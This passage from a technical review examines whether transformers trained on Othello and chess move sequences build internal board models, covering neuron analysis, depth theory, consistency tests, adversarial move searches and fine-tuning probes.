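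Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The team called these clock neurons and suggested that they adjust the probabilities of moves that are common at certain stages. For example, nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but corners often become legal later. A clock neuron could capture this pattern without any information about the board.

### Finding rules automatically

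Examining neurons one at a time is slow and can lead researchers to pick the clearest examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* instead fits a decision tree to each neuron, using data from 6,000 games. Each tree predicts how strongly its neuron fires from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the contents of the 64 squares, the latest move and the discs it turned over.

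In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may contribute to computations that involve many neurons, or follow rules that take more than four questions to express. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network's predictions stayed accurate. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average values, made the predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

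The researchers also tested whether the network uses neurons for the lines that their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one line, then compared boards where that line made the move legal with boards where the other line did.

| Cases in which the move's probability fell below (%) | Targeted line, 60 squares | Other line, 60 squares | Targeted line, 48 squares | Other line, 48 squares |
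|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| 5% of its original value | 19.1 | 6.2 | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| 1% of its original value | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

Across all squares, the effect was three to four times as common for the targeted line. For the larger ratios in the last two columns, the researchers excluded the 12 squares next to the centre after seeing weaker results there. Even without those squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The neurons contribute to the predictions as described, but other parts of the network can often make up for their loss.

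Some of these other parts may be circuits like Maar's, which pass changes of ownership from move to move. The researchers list this as a limitation, since trees for individual neurons cannot detect such circuits. Zhang (2026) applied trees to sparse features, such as those an autoencoder finds, in a transformer trained in a similarly controlled setting. A single tree per feature fully explained more than 70% of them. The main obstacle for the rest was a lack of suitable yes-or-no descriptions, which affected 13% to 20% of features.

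### What theory says about depth

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) compared two general methods a transformer can use to track a changing state. The first uses one layer per update, so T updates take T layers. The second combines updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the number of layers is proportional to log T. Six rounds of pairing are enough for up to 64 moves.

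*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that trained networks use pairing to track objects through a series of rearrangements. Some networks first narrowed down the answer by working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

Pairing works well for rearrangements because each one has the same effect whatever the current order. Two successive rearrangements of five objects are equivalent to a single one, and there are only 120 possibilities. In Othello, a move's effect depends on the board, so a network that combined C5 and C6 before it had computed the board would have to store the pair's effect on every possible board. The vectors in Liu and colleagues' general construction grow in proportion to the number of states. Just ten squares with three possible contents each allow 59,049 combinations,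 while Othello-GPT's vectors have 512 numbers. Othello-GPT therefore has enough layers for the general method, but its vectors are too small.

The best-known limit for chess comes from Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They showed how to turn swaps of five objects into chess moves. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8 to e8. Twelve moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, while a white piece steps back and forth between a1 and b1:

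```
Black:  a8-a7   c8-c6   a7-c7   c6-a6   c7-c8   a6-a8
White:  a1-b1   b1-a1   a1-b1   b1-a1   a1-b1   b1-a1
```

A network that could track the board through every chess game could also track every sequence of swaps. Tracking swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track chess games of every length.

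This result does not rule out that the game networks track the board perfectly. The proof leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, and it allows games of any length. It also assumes that each move lists its starting and ending squares. Chess-GPT instead takes standard notation as input, which names the piece and so may make tracking easier. Othello games last at most 60 moves, so a network of constant depth could in principle memorise every game, though Liu and colleagues point out that it would have to be exceptionally wide.

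Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to track any system with a fixed, finite set of states through 107 inputs. Their construction repeats a block of eight layers and then adds nine more, so it needs more layers than Othello-GPT has. But it only shows that a depth is sufficient, and a particular game may need fewer layers.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by analogy with updates to program variables. The easiest kind sets a variable once and never changes it. A harder kind can overwrite the variable with a new value, and the hardest can swap variables. Occupancy in Othello belongs to the easiest kind, which is consistent with the network computing it in a single attention step. A flip overwrites a square's colour with that of the player who moved,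 but whether it happens depends on other squares, so colour is harder to compute.

These classes are only a rough guide to what networks learn. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers learned tasks both inside and outside the classes that earlier theory proposed. Direct tests on chess suggest that a few layers can do much of the computation. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters.

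Walker and Lyons trained transformers and recurrent networks on the correct board positions. With one or two layers, the transformers did much worse than the recurrent networks. With four layers, every type of network got the entire position right at least 99.8% of the time in human games, and between 92.5% and 98.1% of the time in random games of the same length. These results show that a shallow transformer can compute the board, but not that training it to predict the next move leads it to do so.

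### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the network always derived legal moves from a finished board, it would have to complete the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top N predictions were exactly the N legal moves. They obtained each layer's predictions by applying the matrix that produces the network's final scores to the residual stream after that layer.

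From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. A network doesn't need every square to find the legal moves, so the team repeated the test with looser requirements. One version required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and another required only the squares that made the moves legal. The legal moves still often appeared in an earlier layer than the required squares.

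Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule, such as predicting empty squares surrounded by certain discs, may be enough to predict legal moves. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. The network might compute the board less accurately because simple rules are enough, or it might use such rules because the board is hard to compute.

The network's easier methods are imperfect. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This figure is much higher than the model's usual error rate because it includes all the probability on illegal moves, even when the top prediction is legal.

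The network still uses the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited its representation of the board in 1,000 positions after move 30 and found an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The average with edits was almost as low as the one for all stages of the game. They suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a quick prediction that later layers refine using the board.

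Hazineh and colleagues' edits to single layers, by contrast, had less effect later in the game. The two results are compatible if the network predicts moves using both its board representation and simpler rules, since a single edit often can't override those rules but a strong edit repeated at every layer can.

### Is a board built from local rules a world model?

The argument against calling the bag of heuristics a world model is that the network seems to lack the general rule for trapping discs. A short program can apply that rule to any line on any board without error. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and uses separate neurons for different parts of the board, at least one of which ignores the colours that matter. On this view, the heuristics are a more elaborate form of surface statistics. They work on ordinary boards because they correct each other, and they could fail on boards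 where too many of them are wrong at once. The 2024 team suggested that such cases might explain the network's rare illegal predictions, but did not test this.

The argument for saying the network has a world model is that having one depends on what the network represents and uses, regardless of how it computes that representation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats Othello-GPT as having an internal model of both the board and the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that the internal board matches the logical structure of the game from a player's point of view. Both arguments rely largely on probes and edits, which support the claim about the board better than the claim about the rules.

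The many local rules seem to share one representation of the board. The researchers who fitted decision trees removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. The test covers only linear encodings in one layer, but it suggests that the network does not keep a second copy of the board there.

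Parallel computation should also produce local rules. A program that checks legal moves with a loop runs many small tests in sequence, one for each line of squares. If a computer ran all the tests at once, an observer would see hundreds of separate checks and no loop. The lack of a visible general algorithm in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that it has learned only heuristics. A better test is whether a short description could generate all its local rules.

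The two halves of the computation may work differently. The pattern neurons seem close to implementing the actual rule for legal moves case by case, because a single sentence about trapping discs generates all 960 patterns, and neurons detect nearly all of them at the looser threshold. L1N421 looks more like a heuristic, since it uses whether a square is occupied as an easier substitute for who owns the disc.

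Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model allows for such mixtures. It requires only approximate equality, so a network can meet it and still rely partly on brittle heuristics. They cite Othello-GPT as an example, and say its world model explains only part of its behaviour. Here, "world model" means a board state that the network represents and uses. To predict later states, the network would need a way to update the board for a move not yet played, but L1N421 updates three squares only after A4 has appeared in the list of moves.

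## Tests of consistency under unusual play

If Othello-GPT builds its board from many local rules, those rules might produce different boards for the same position, depending on the moves that led to it. Researchers can check for this without looking inside the network by giving it legal but unusual move sequences and testing whether its predictions fit a single board.

In chess, the openings 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nf3 lead to the same position, with White's knights on c3 and f3, one black knight on f6, and Black to move. Apart from the rules on repeated positions, the same continuations are legal after both openings. A network that bases its predictions on the board should accept the same continuations after both. A network that relies on the latest moves in the text might not, because the last move is Nc3 in one opening and Nf3 in the other.

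### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. Compression tests whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, as in the knight example. Distinction tests whether it separates histories that lead to different states. In both tests, a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%.

As cumulative Connect-4 shows, two states can allow the same next moves and differ only later. The measures therefore use the boundary between the states, which is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at the last move. In Othello, White has the same three replies whether Black opens with C5 or D6. The shortest continuations in the boundary are "C6, C7" and "C6, D6", which are legal after C5 but not after D6.

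A network also has a boundary of its own, made up of continuations that it accepts after one history but rejects at the last move after the other. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries:

- boundary recall = the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and not after the second
- boundary precision = the share of the network's boundary that is in fact legal from the first state and not from the second

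Suppose a network correctly accepts "C6, D6" only after C5, but wrongly accepts "C6, C7" after both openings. It detects one of the two shortest differences, so its recall on them is 1/2. Suppose it also accepts "C4, C3" after C5 but rejects it after D6, although that sequence is legal after both. Its own boundary then contains one real difference and one false one, so its precision is 1/2.

In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. Recall is therefore undefined, and precision is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The researchers cannot check every continuation, so they sample 30 from the network after one history and count the test as failed if the network rejects any of them after the other. Because 30 samples can miss an inconsistency, the score is an upper limit.

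### Othello results

Vafa and colleagues found pairs of histories for Othello by simulating 1,000 random games and choosing boards that at least two of the games had reached. They tested both of the original Othello-GPT networks.

| Score from 0 to 1 | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship version | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
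| Synthetic version | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version's predictions hardly depend on which sequence of moves led to a position. This is good evidence that they reflect a single board, at least early in the game. Most positions that more than one sequence of moves reaches probably occur early, because random games soon diverge.

The championship version's low scores are harder to interpret because they could reflect a poor model of the board, knowledge of human preferences, or both. Even a perfect forecaster of human play would give many legal but poor moves a probability below 1%, so it would miss parts of the true boundary. It might also fail the compression test. People who reach the same position through different opening move orders may play differently from there, and a small difference in probability is enough to put a move on opposite sides of the 1% line.

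### Forced detours

A second test avoids this problem because it requires only that the network's moves be legal. As the network plays out a game, the researchers replace each of its moves with a fixed probability. The replacement is either a random legal move or the legal move that the network ranks lowest. Vafa and colleagues counted the games in which the network never chose an illegal move.

| Games without an illegal move (%), by chance of a detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
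|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship version, random detours | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship version, lowest-ranked moves | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic version, random detours | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic version, lowest-ranked moves | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The scores without detours mean little, because a network that starts from the same position and always plays its top choice would repeat the same game. With detours, the network trained on synthetic games still plays almost perfectly, even when half of its moves are replaced with the ones it ranked last.

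Unfamiliar play makes the championship version less reliable, but more gradually than it appears from the table, because part of the drop comes from scoring whole games. At its usual error rate of 5.17% per move, only about 6% of games would stay legal over 54 moves, roughly the number it chooses when 10% of moves are detours. The observed 5% therefore doesn't indicate that random detours at that rate cause any extra difficulty. When half of the moves are detours, it chooses only about 30, and it would have to make errors on about 14% of them, nearly three times its usual rate, for just 1% of games to stay legal.

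### A contrast from Manhattan

Legal predictions and an accurate probe do not guarantee a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, written as compass directions. Nearly all of its predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model's compression score was only 0.50. The team reconstructed a street map from the model's routes and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They got a much better map from true routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, so isolated errors do not explain the result.

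More training helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same routes for six passes instead of one. Compression rose to 0.65. When random detours replaced 75% of the turns, 85% of routes stayed legal, compared with 74% in the original study. They also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. This model reached a compression of 0.71 and kept 95% of routes legal, and the remaining errors in its map were mostly local.

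### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Random detours may miss a network's weakest points, so Balogh and Jelasity searched for them. They call a network sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal history s after which the game continues. Here m(s) is the move that the network ranks highest and W(s) is the set of legal moves. Soundness doesn't require a network to give every legal move some probability, so it does not penalise a preference for good moves. A single illegal prediction disproves it.

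In each test game, an attacking program plays White and the network plays Black. The game starts with ten moves from one of the network's training games. The attacker then plays only legal moves, and wins if the network predicts an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The most direct attack tries each legal move for White and chooses the one after which a single illegal reply has the highest probability:

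score(a) = max M(r | s, a), over all illegal replies r,

where M is the probability that the network gives to reply r after history s and White's move a. The other attacks use different scores. The table shows how often each one succeeded in 1,000 games against networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction. In the last column, 60 random legal moves replace the familiar opening.

| White's choice of move, with success rate (%) | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
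|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most probable | 97 | about 39 | 86 |
| Makes a board probe most inaccurate | 54 | about 6 | 25 |
| Has the lowest probability under the network | 52 | about 7 | 37 |
| Random | 67 | 11 | 50 |
| Has the highest probability under the network | 17 | 29 | 35 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on 500,000 games lost almost every game against the strongest attack. The network trained on human games from Lichess looks much more robust, but mostly in familiar positions. The strongest attack succeeded against it 67% of the time after 20 random moves and 79% of the time after 40. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network's moves normally bring the game back towards positions like those in its training data, because it gives high probability to only a few good moves.

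A network can lose these games by making an illegal move or by falsely predicting that the game is over. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 45% of games and in 50% forced a false prediction that the game was over. For most of the other networks and attacks, illegal moves were the main cause of losses.

### Which training choices helped

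Balogh and Jelasity trained each network in one of four ways. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second used training targets that give equal probability to all legal options. On the first move, for example, White can move eight pawns and two knights, so each of their ten squares gets a target of 1/10. If the pawn on e2 moves, e3 and e4 get 1/2 each. These targets give the network information about the rules that the moves alone do not. The other two ways added a task to each of these methods, in which a linear probe on the last layer had to output the board.

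The next table gives the success rates of a variant of the strongest attack, which maximises the total probability of all illegal replies.

| Attack success (%) | Next token | Next token and board | All legal moves | All legal moves and board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random games | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 10 million random games | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
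| 500,000 high-quality games | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 million games by chess engines | 64.4 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| 16 million human games | 48.1 | 41.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

Training on more games helped most reliably, though the effect is clearer in the length of the games than in the final success rates. Against the first attack, the network trained on 500,000 random games lasted an average of 21 moves after the opening, while the one trained on 10 million lasted 52. Learning to output the board made little difference.

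Networks trained on human or engine games seem to perform much worse when they are trained on all legal moves, partly because their games last longer. When White played random moves, games against the network trained this way on human games lasted 132 moves on average, compared with 50 for the ordinary version. The ordinary network imitates people trying to win, so it probably checkmates a random opponent fairly quickly. The other network is no more likely to choose good moves than bad ones, so its games continue towards 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Beyond that length, the networks suddenly become very unreliable.

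Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the networks don't use an abstract board, since an abstract board would not depend on the length of the game. However, these networks learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and training never adjusted the vectors for places beyond the longest games, so even a network with a good board could fail there. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which represents places in the input in a more general way. Some of these could predict legal moves beyond 150 moves, but they were even less sound overall and made most of their errors earlier, so input length doesn't explain all the failures.

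### Does the probed board affect the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they read with probes have no causal role in most of their networks. One reason is that their attack on the probe made it less accurate but rarely led the network trained on human games to predict an illegal move. In 81% of the cases where it did, the predicted move was also illegal on the board that the probe read.

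The researchers also calculated which direction the final activations would have to move in to improve the probe's reading of the board, and which direction would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every network, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034. This was true even of networks trained to output the board, whose probes read almost every square correctly when trained on the larger datasets.

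These findings seem to conflict with the successful edits in Chess-GPT, possibly because the studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, but Karvonen's single-layer edits worked best in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the last one. A network could use the board in its middle layers to score moves and still carry a readable copy to the last layer, where nothing depends on it.

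Karvonen changed the model's internal board while keeping the moves the same, which directly tests the board's effect. The attack on the probe changes the moves, so it also changes everything else the network computes from them. Nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity's results are therefore good evidence against a causal role for the board in the last layer, but they do not show whether earlier layers use it.

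The 81% figure also suggests that many errors occur when the network derives legal moves from its representation of the board. The probe only measures where the pieces are, but predicting a legal move also requires computing, for example, whether moving a piece would expose its king to check.

### Random games and expert games

In Othello, the network trained on random games did much better on tests of consistency than the one trained on championship games. Random play leads to many positions that sensible players avoid, so a network has to learn rules that work in more positions. Random games also show more clearly which moves are legal. In expert games, illegal moves never occur and terrible legal moves almost never do, so training pushes the probabilities of both towards zero. Random players choose terrible moves as often as good ones, so the network has to distinguish terrible moves from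 illegal ones.

Two chess experiments suggest that both explanations matter. Training on all legal moves removes the players' preferences but keeps the positions from human games. With this change, the network trained on 16 million human games recognised 61% of checkmates and stalemates as the end of the game with no earlier false prediction, up from 31%. Walker and Lyons trained networks on correct boards, with no moves to predict. These networks still did worse on random games than on human games of the same length, so a narrow range of positions is a disadvantage even when preferences play no part in training.

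The Manhattan networks help separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of the amount of training. Two networks had the same number of parameters, but one learned from random routes and the other from nearly shortest routes. The second processed more tokens in total, with five passes over 1.7 billion compared with one pass over 4.7 billion, but it scored lower on both compression (0.05, against 0.50) and distinction recall (0.24, against 1.00).

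The evidence from chess is more mixed. A network trained on 10 million random games recognised 68% of checkmates and stalemates, whereas one trained on 8 million engine games recognised only 25%, although the games in both sets always ended according to the rules. But the strongest attack succeeded more often against the randomly trained network than against the one trained on human games, even when the human-game network started from unfamiliar positions. Random games are also longer on average (97 moves compared with 70 for the human games), which gives an attacker more chances.

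The number of training games probably explains much of the championship Othello network's weakness, as Karvonen suspected. Chess-GPT's success supports this, as does the finding that chess networks trained on more games resist attacks better. But the number of games does not explain everything, because a network trained on 16 million human games still became much less reliable after random openings. A cleaner test would be to train one Othello network on human games and another on the same number of random games, then apply the same consistency measures to both.

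### No board or an imperfect one?

An illegal prediction proves that a network is unsound, but both a network with no board and one with a slightly faulty board can make it. An attack's success rate is also a poor measure of how faulty the board is, because the attacker searches many positions. If it considered 30 legal moves on each of 25 turns, it would search 750 positions. The network trained on 10 million random games normally makes an illegal prediction 0.14% of the time, so if errors were independent, about 65% of games would contain at least one error among those positions. The actual success rate of 97% suggests that the attack also finds regions where errors are concentrated, but it would often succeed even against a network that is nearly always right.

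The kinds of errors networks make support the idea of an imperfect model. A network that moves a piece from an empty square or moves its opponent's piece has clearly lost track of the board. Balogh and Jelasity found that other errors were always among the most common, such as choosing a piece that is blocked or can't answer a check, jumping over a piece, or placing the king next to the other king. These errors could come from an incorrect model of the board or from misapplying the rules to a correct one.

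In earlier work, Toshniwal and colleagues found that adding letters for piece types to the training games made networks better at following each piece's movement rule. The added letters did not consistently reduce moves through other pieces or moves that left the king in check.

A network that receives the position directly, instead of reconstructing it from the moves, can still make some of the same mistakes. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that such a network made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 95.96% of the time in Horde, in which one side has a large army of pawns. On unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their king.

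The best evidence against a general model of the board is that the network's reliability depends on how the game has been played. A program that implements the rules of chess can update a strange position as easily as a familiar one, but the chess network trained on human games makes many more illegal predictions after random openings. This would be expected if the network uses learned rules that work mainly for the positions people reach. Those rules could still produce an accurate board in most ordinary games, so the result is stronger evidence against a complete and general model than against the network having any internal board.

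The consistency of a network's errors would help to show whether it has a coherent model of the game. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein tested whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes when asked for the same information in different ways. Its mistakes were consistent across wordings and languages, but often not across substantially different prompts. In chess, researchers could give a network several move orders that reach the same position and compare the illegal moves it predicts. If the same errors appeared every time, the network would probably have a coherent but faulty model of the game. Errors that changed with the move order would mean that its predictions depend on how the position was reached as well as on the position itself.

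## Transfer to new tasks and changed rules

Someone who can follow a game of Othello can also tell who is ahead or learn a variant of the game without starting from scratch. A network with a general model of the board should have a similar advantage. Researchers have tested this by teaching trained networks new tasks that depend on the board, and by training networks on several sets of rules at once.

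### Random labels for boards

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to settle on when it has few examples. The researchers continue training a network on a small new task (fine-tuning) and then examine its answers for other inputs, rather than reading its activations as the probes described earlier do.

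For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so all move lists that lead to the same board share a label. They fine-tuned one copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists, then repeated this with new labels until they had 100 copies. They then checked whether each copy gave the same answer for two move lists that reach the same board. They did not score the answers as right or wrong, because a copy cannot infer the random labels of other boards from those it has seen.

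In this invented example, two move lists lead to board X and two lead to board Y, which is board X rotated 180 degrees.

| Answers | C5, C6, D6 (board X) | D6, C6, C5 (board X) | F4, F3, E3 (board Y) | E3, F3, F4 (board Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test gives two scores:

- Respecting state is how often the answers agree for lists that reach the same board. Here they agree in 7 of 8 comparisons, and only copy 3 splits a board.
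- Distinguishing state is how often the answers differ for lists that reach different boards. Here they differ in 6 of 16 comparisons.

Two boards receive the same random label half of the time, so even an ideal learner would give different answers in only half of the second kind of comparison. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. The simplest rescaling gives 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 0.75 for respecting and 2 × 6/16 = 0.75 for distinguishing. The two scores need to be read together, because a network that always answered 1 would score 1 for respecting and 0 for distinguishing, and one that guessed separately for every list would score 0 for respecting and 1 for distinguishing.

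Random games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well by recognising which squares the players have used. To prevent this, the researchers tested 210 openings that all use the same ten squares in different orders. But the test also includes the shorter beginnings of these openings, which can still differ in the squares they use.

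### The Othello scores

Vafa and colleagues trained five network designs on 20 million random games. One was a 12-layer transformer, and the other four pass a running state from move to move. Those four were a basic recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which has extra controls over what it keeps, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design. The top prediction was legal at least 99.2% of the time for every design, and 99.9% for the transformer. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned networks with no prior training on games.

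| | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

With the simple rescaling above, the trained transformer's scores mean it gave the same answer for about 85% of pairs with the same board and different answers for about 31% of pairs with different boards. An ideal learner would reach 100% and 50%. Training on games made the transformer no better at giving the same answer for the same board, and clearly worse at distinguishing different boards. The other four designs became better at giving the same answer for the same board but worse at distinguishing different boards.

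A model can do well on the test in a much simpler world, where a token moves along a line of five positions. There, the trained LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921, and the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that the models succeeded on the simplest examples, but that this success faded quickly as the examples became more complex.

The scores also depended on the amount of new training data. With 10 labelled examples, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting and 0.363 for distinguishing. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The transformer became less consistent within each board as it saw more examples, whereas a network learning to label boards should have become more consistent. It behaved as if it were learning labels for particular move lists.

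### Counting discs

The same networks did much better on tasks with a simple connection to the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict whether Black or White has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge.

| Accuracy (%), untrained → trained on games | Majority | Top or bottom half | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
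| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| RNN | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Learning to predict moves helped every design on every task. The transformer's error rate on the majority task fell from 24.6% to 4.4%. One would expect this drop if the transformer already had a readable board, since "mine" minus "yours" is a simple sum over the squares, and whose turn it is then determines which colour is ahead.

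Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also transfer better to these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but their published scores show the opposite. They combine the two probe scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report the correlations without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating the correlations from the scores of all ten networks gives almost the same values, but a higher ratio goes with a larger loss on the new task. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its distinguishing score is so close to 1 that the formula divides by almost zero. Yet with the simple rescaling above, it gave different answers for about 39% of pairs with the same board. Among the trained networks, the RNN again has the highest ratio, and it has the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. The transfer results are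 therefore stronger evidence that the networks have a reusable board than the random-label test is that they lack one.

### Do networks group boards by their legal moves?

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks have an inductive bias towards the set of legal next moves. Two boards can have the same legal moves but different discs, as with the boards after C5 and after D6. A network that had learned only what it needs to predict the next move might treat such boards alike.

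The first evidence comes from fine-tuning networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to work out the next move. The second comes from splitting the distinguishing score according to whether the two boards have the same legal moves.

| Distinguishing score | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
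|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five designs were more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. If the transformer had grouped boards only by their legal moves, it would have scored close to 1 in the right-hand column, but it scored 0.625. That is almost the same as its overall score of 0.624, so probably at most about 1% of the pairs had the same legal moves. Grouping by legal moves can therefore explain very little of the transformer's low overall score.

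The difference between the columns could also arise because boards with the same legal moves probably tend to share more discs, which would make them easier for any network to confuse. Comparing the results with those from untrained networks, or from pairs of boards that differ in the same number of discs, would test this.

### Why a network learns discs it does not need yet

Networks trained to predict the next move track even discs that have no effect on the current legal moves, although this training doesn't seem to reward it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) investigated why in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They called a disc useful at a given moment if turning it over would change the set of legal moves. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games and used linear probes to read the board. The probes read useful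 discs more accurately than other discs in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To explain this, they divided the training signal for the activations at a given layer and position in the game into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the prediction of the very next move.
- Pre-caching comes from predictions later in the game, because attention at later positions can read what the network computed here.
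- Circuit sharing comes from the use of the same parameters at every position. If the network learns to track a disc where it matters, the same computation also runs where it does not.

Rofin and colleagues trained the network once and fitted the probes. They then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting parameters and order of games, and measured how much each part of every update moved the activations towards their final encoding of the board.

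| Contribution to the encoding (95% interval) | Useful discs | Other discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal had no clear effect on discs that were not useful, but the other two parts did, and circuit sharing contributed most. A task that rewards only legal moves can therefore lead a network to encode nearly the whole board, with weaker encoding of discs that do not currently matter. These numbers cover the 16 central squares and come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much they would vary between networks.

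A transformer also has less need than a recurrent network to keep a complete board at each position. A recurrent network cannot return to earlier moves, so its running state has to be what Teoh and colleagues call a belief state, a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. A transformer can look back at earlier moves, so its activations at one position could leave out a disc that matters only later. Three of the four recurrent designs distinguished boards better than the transformer in the random-label test, but they also did so before training on games, so the difference may have little to do with what they learned from Othello.

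### What fine-tuning measures

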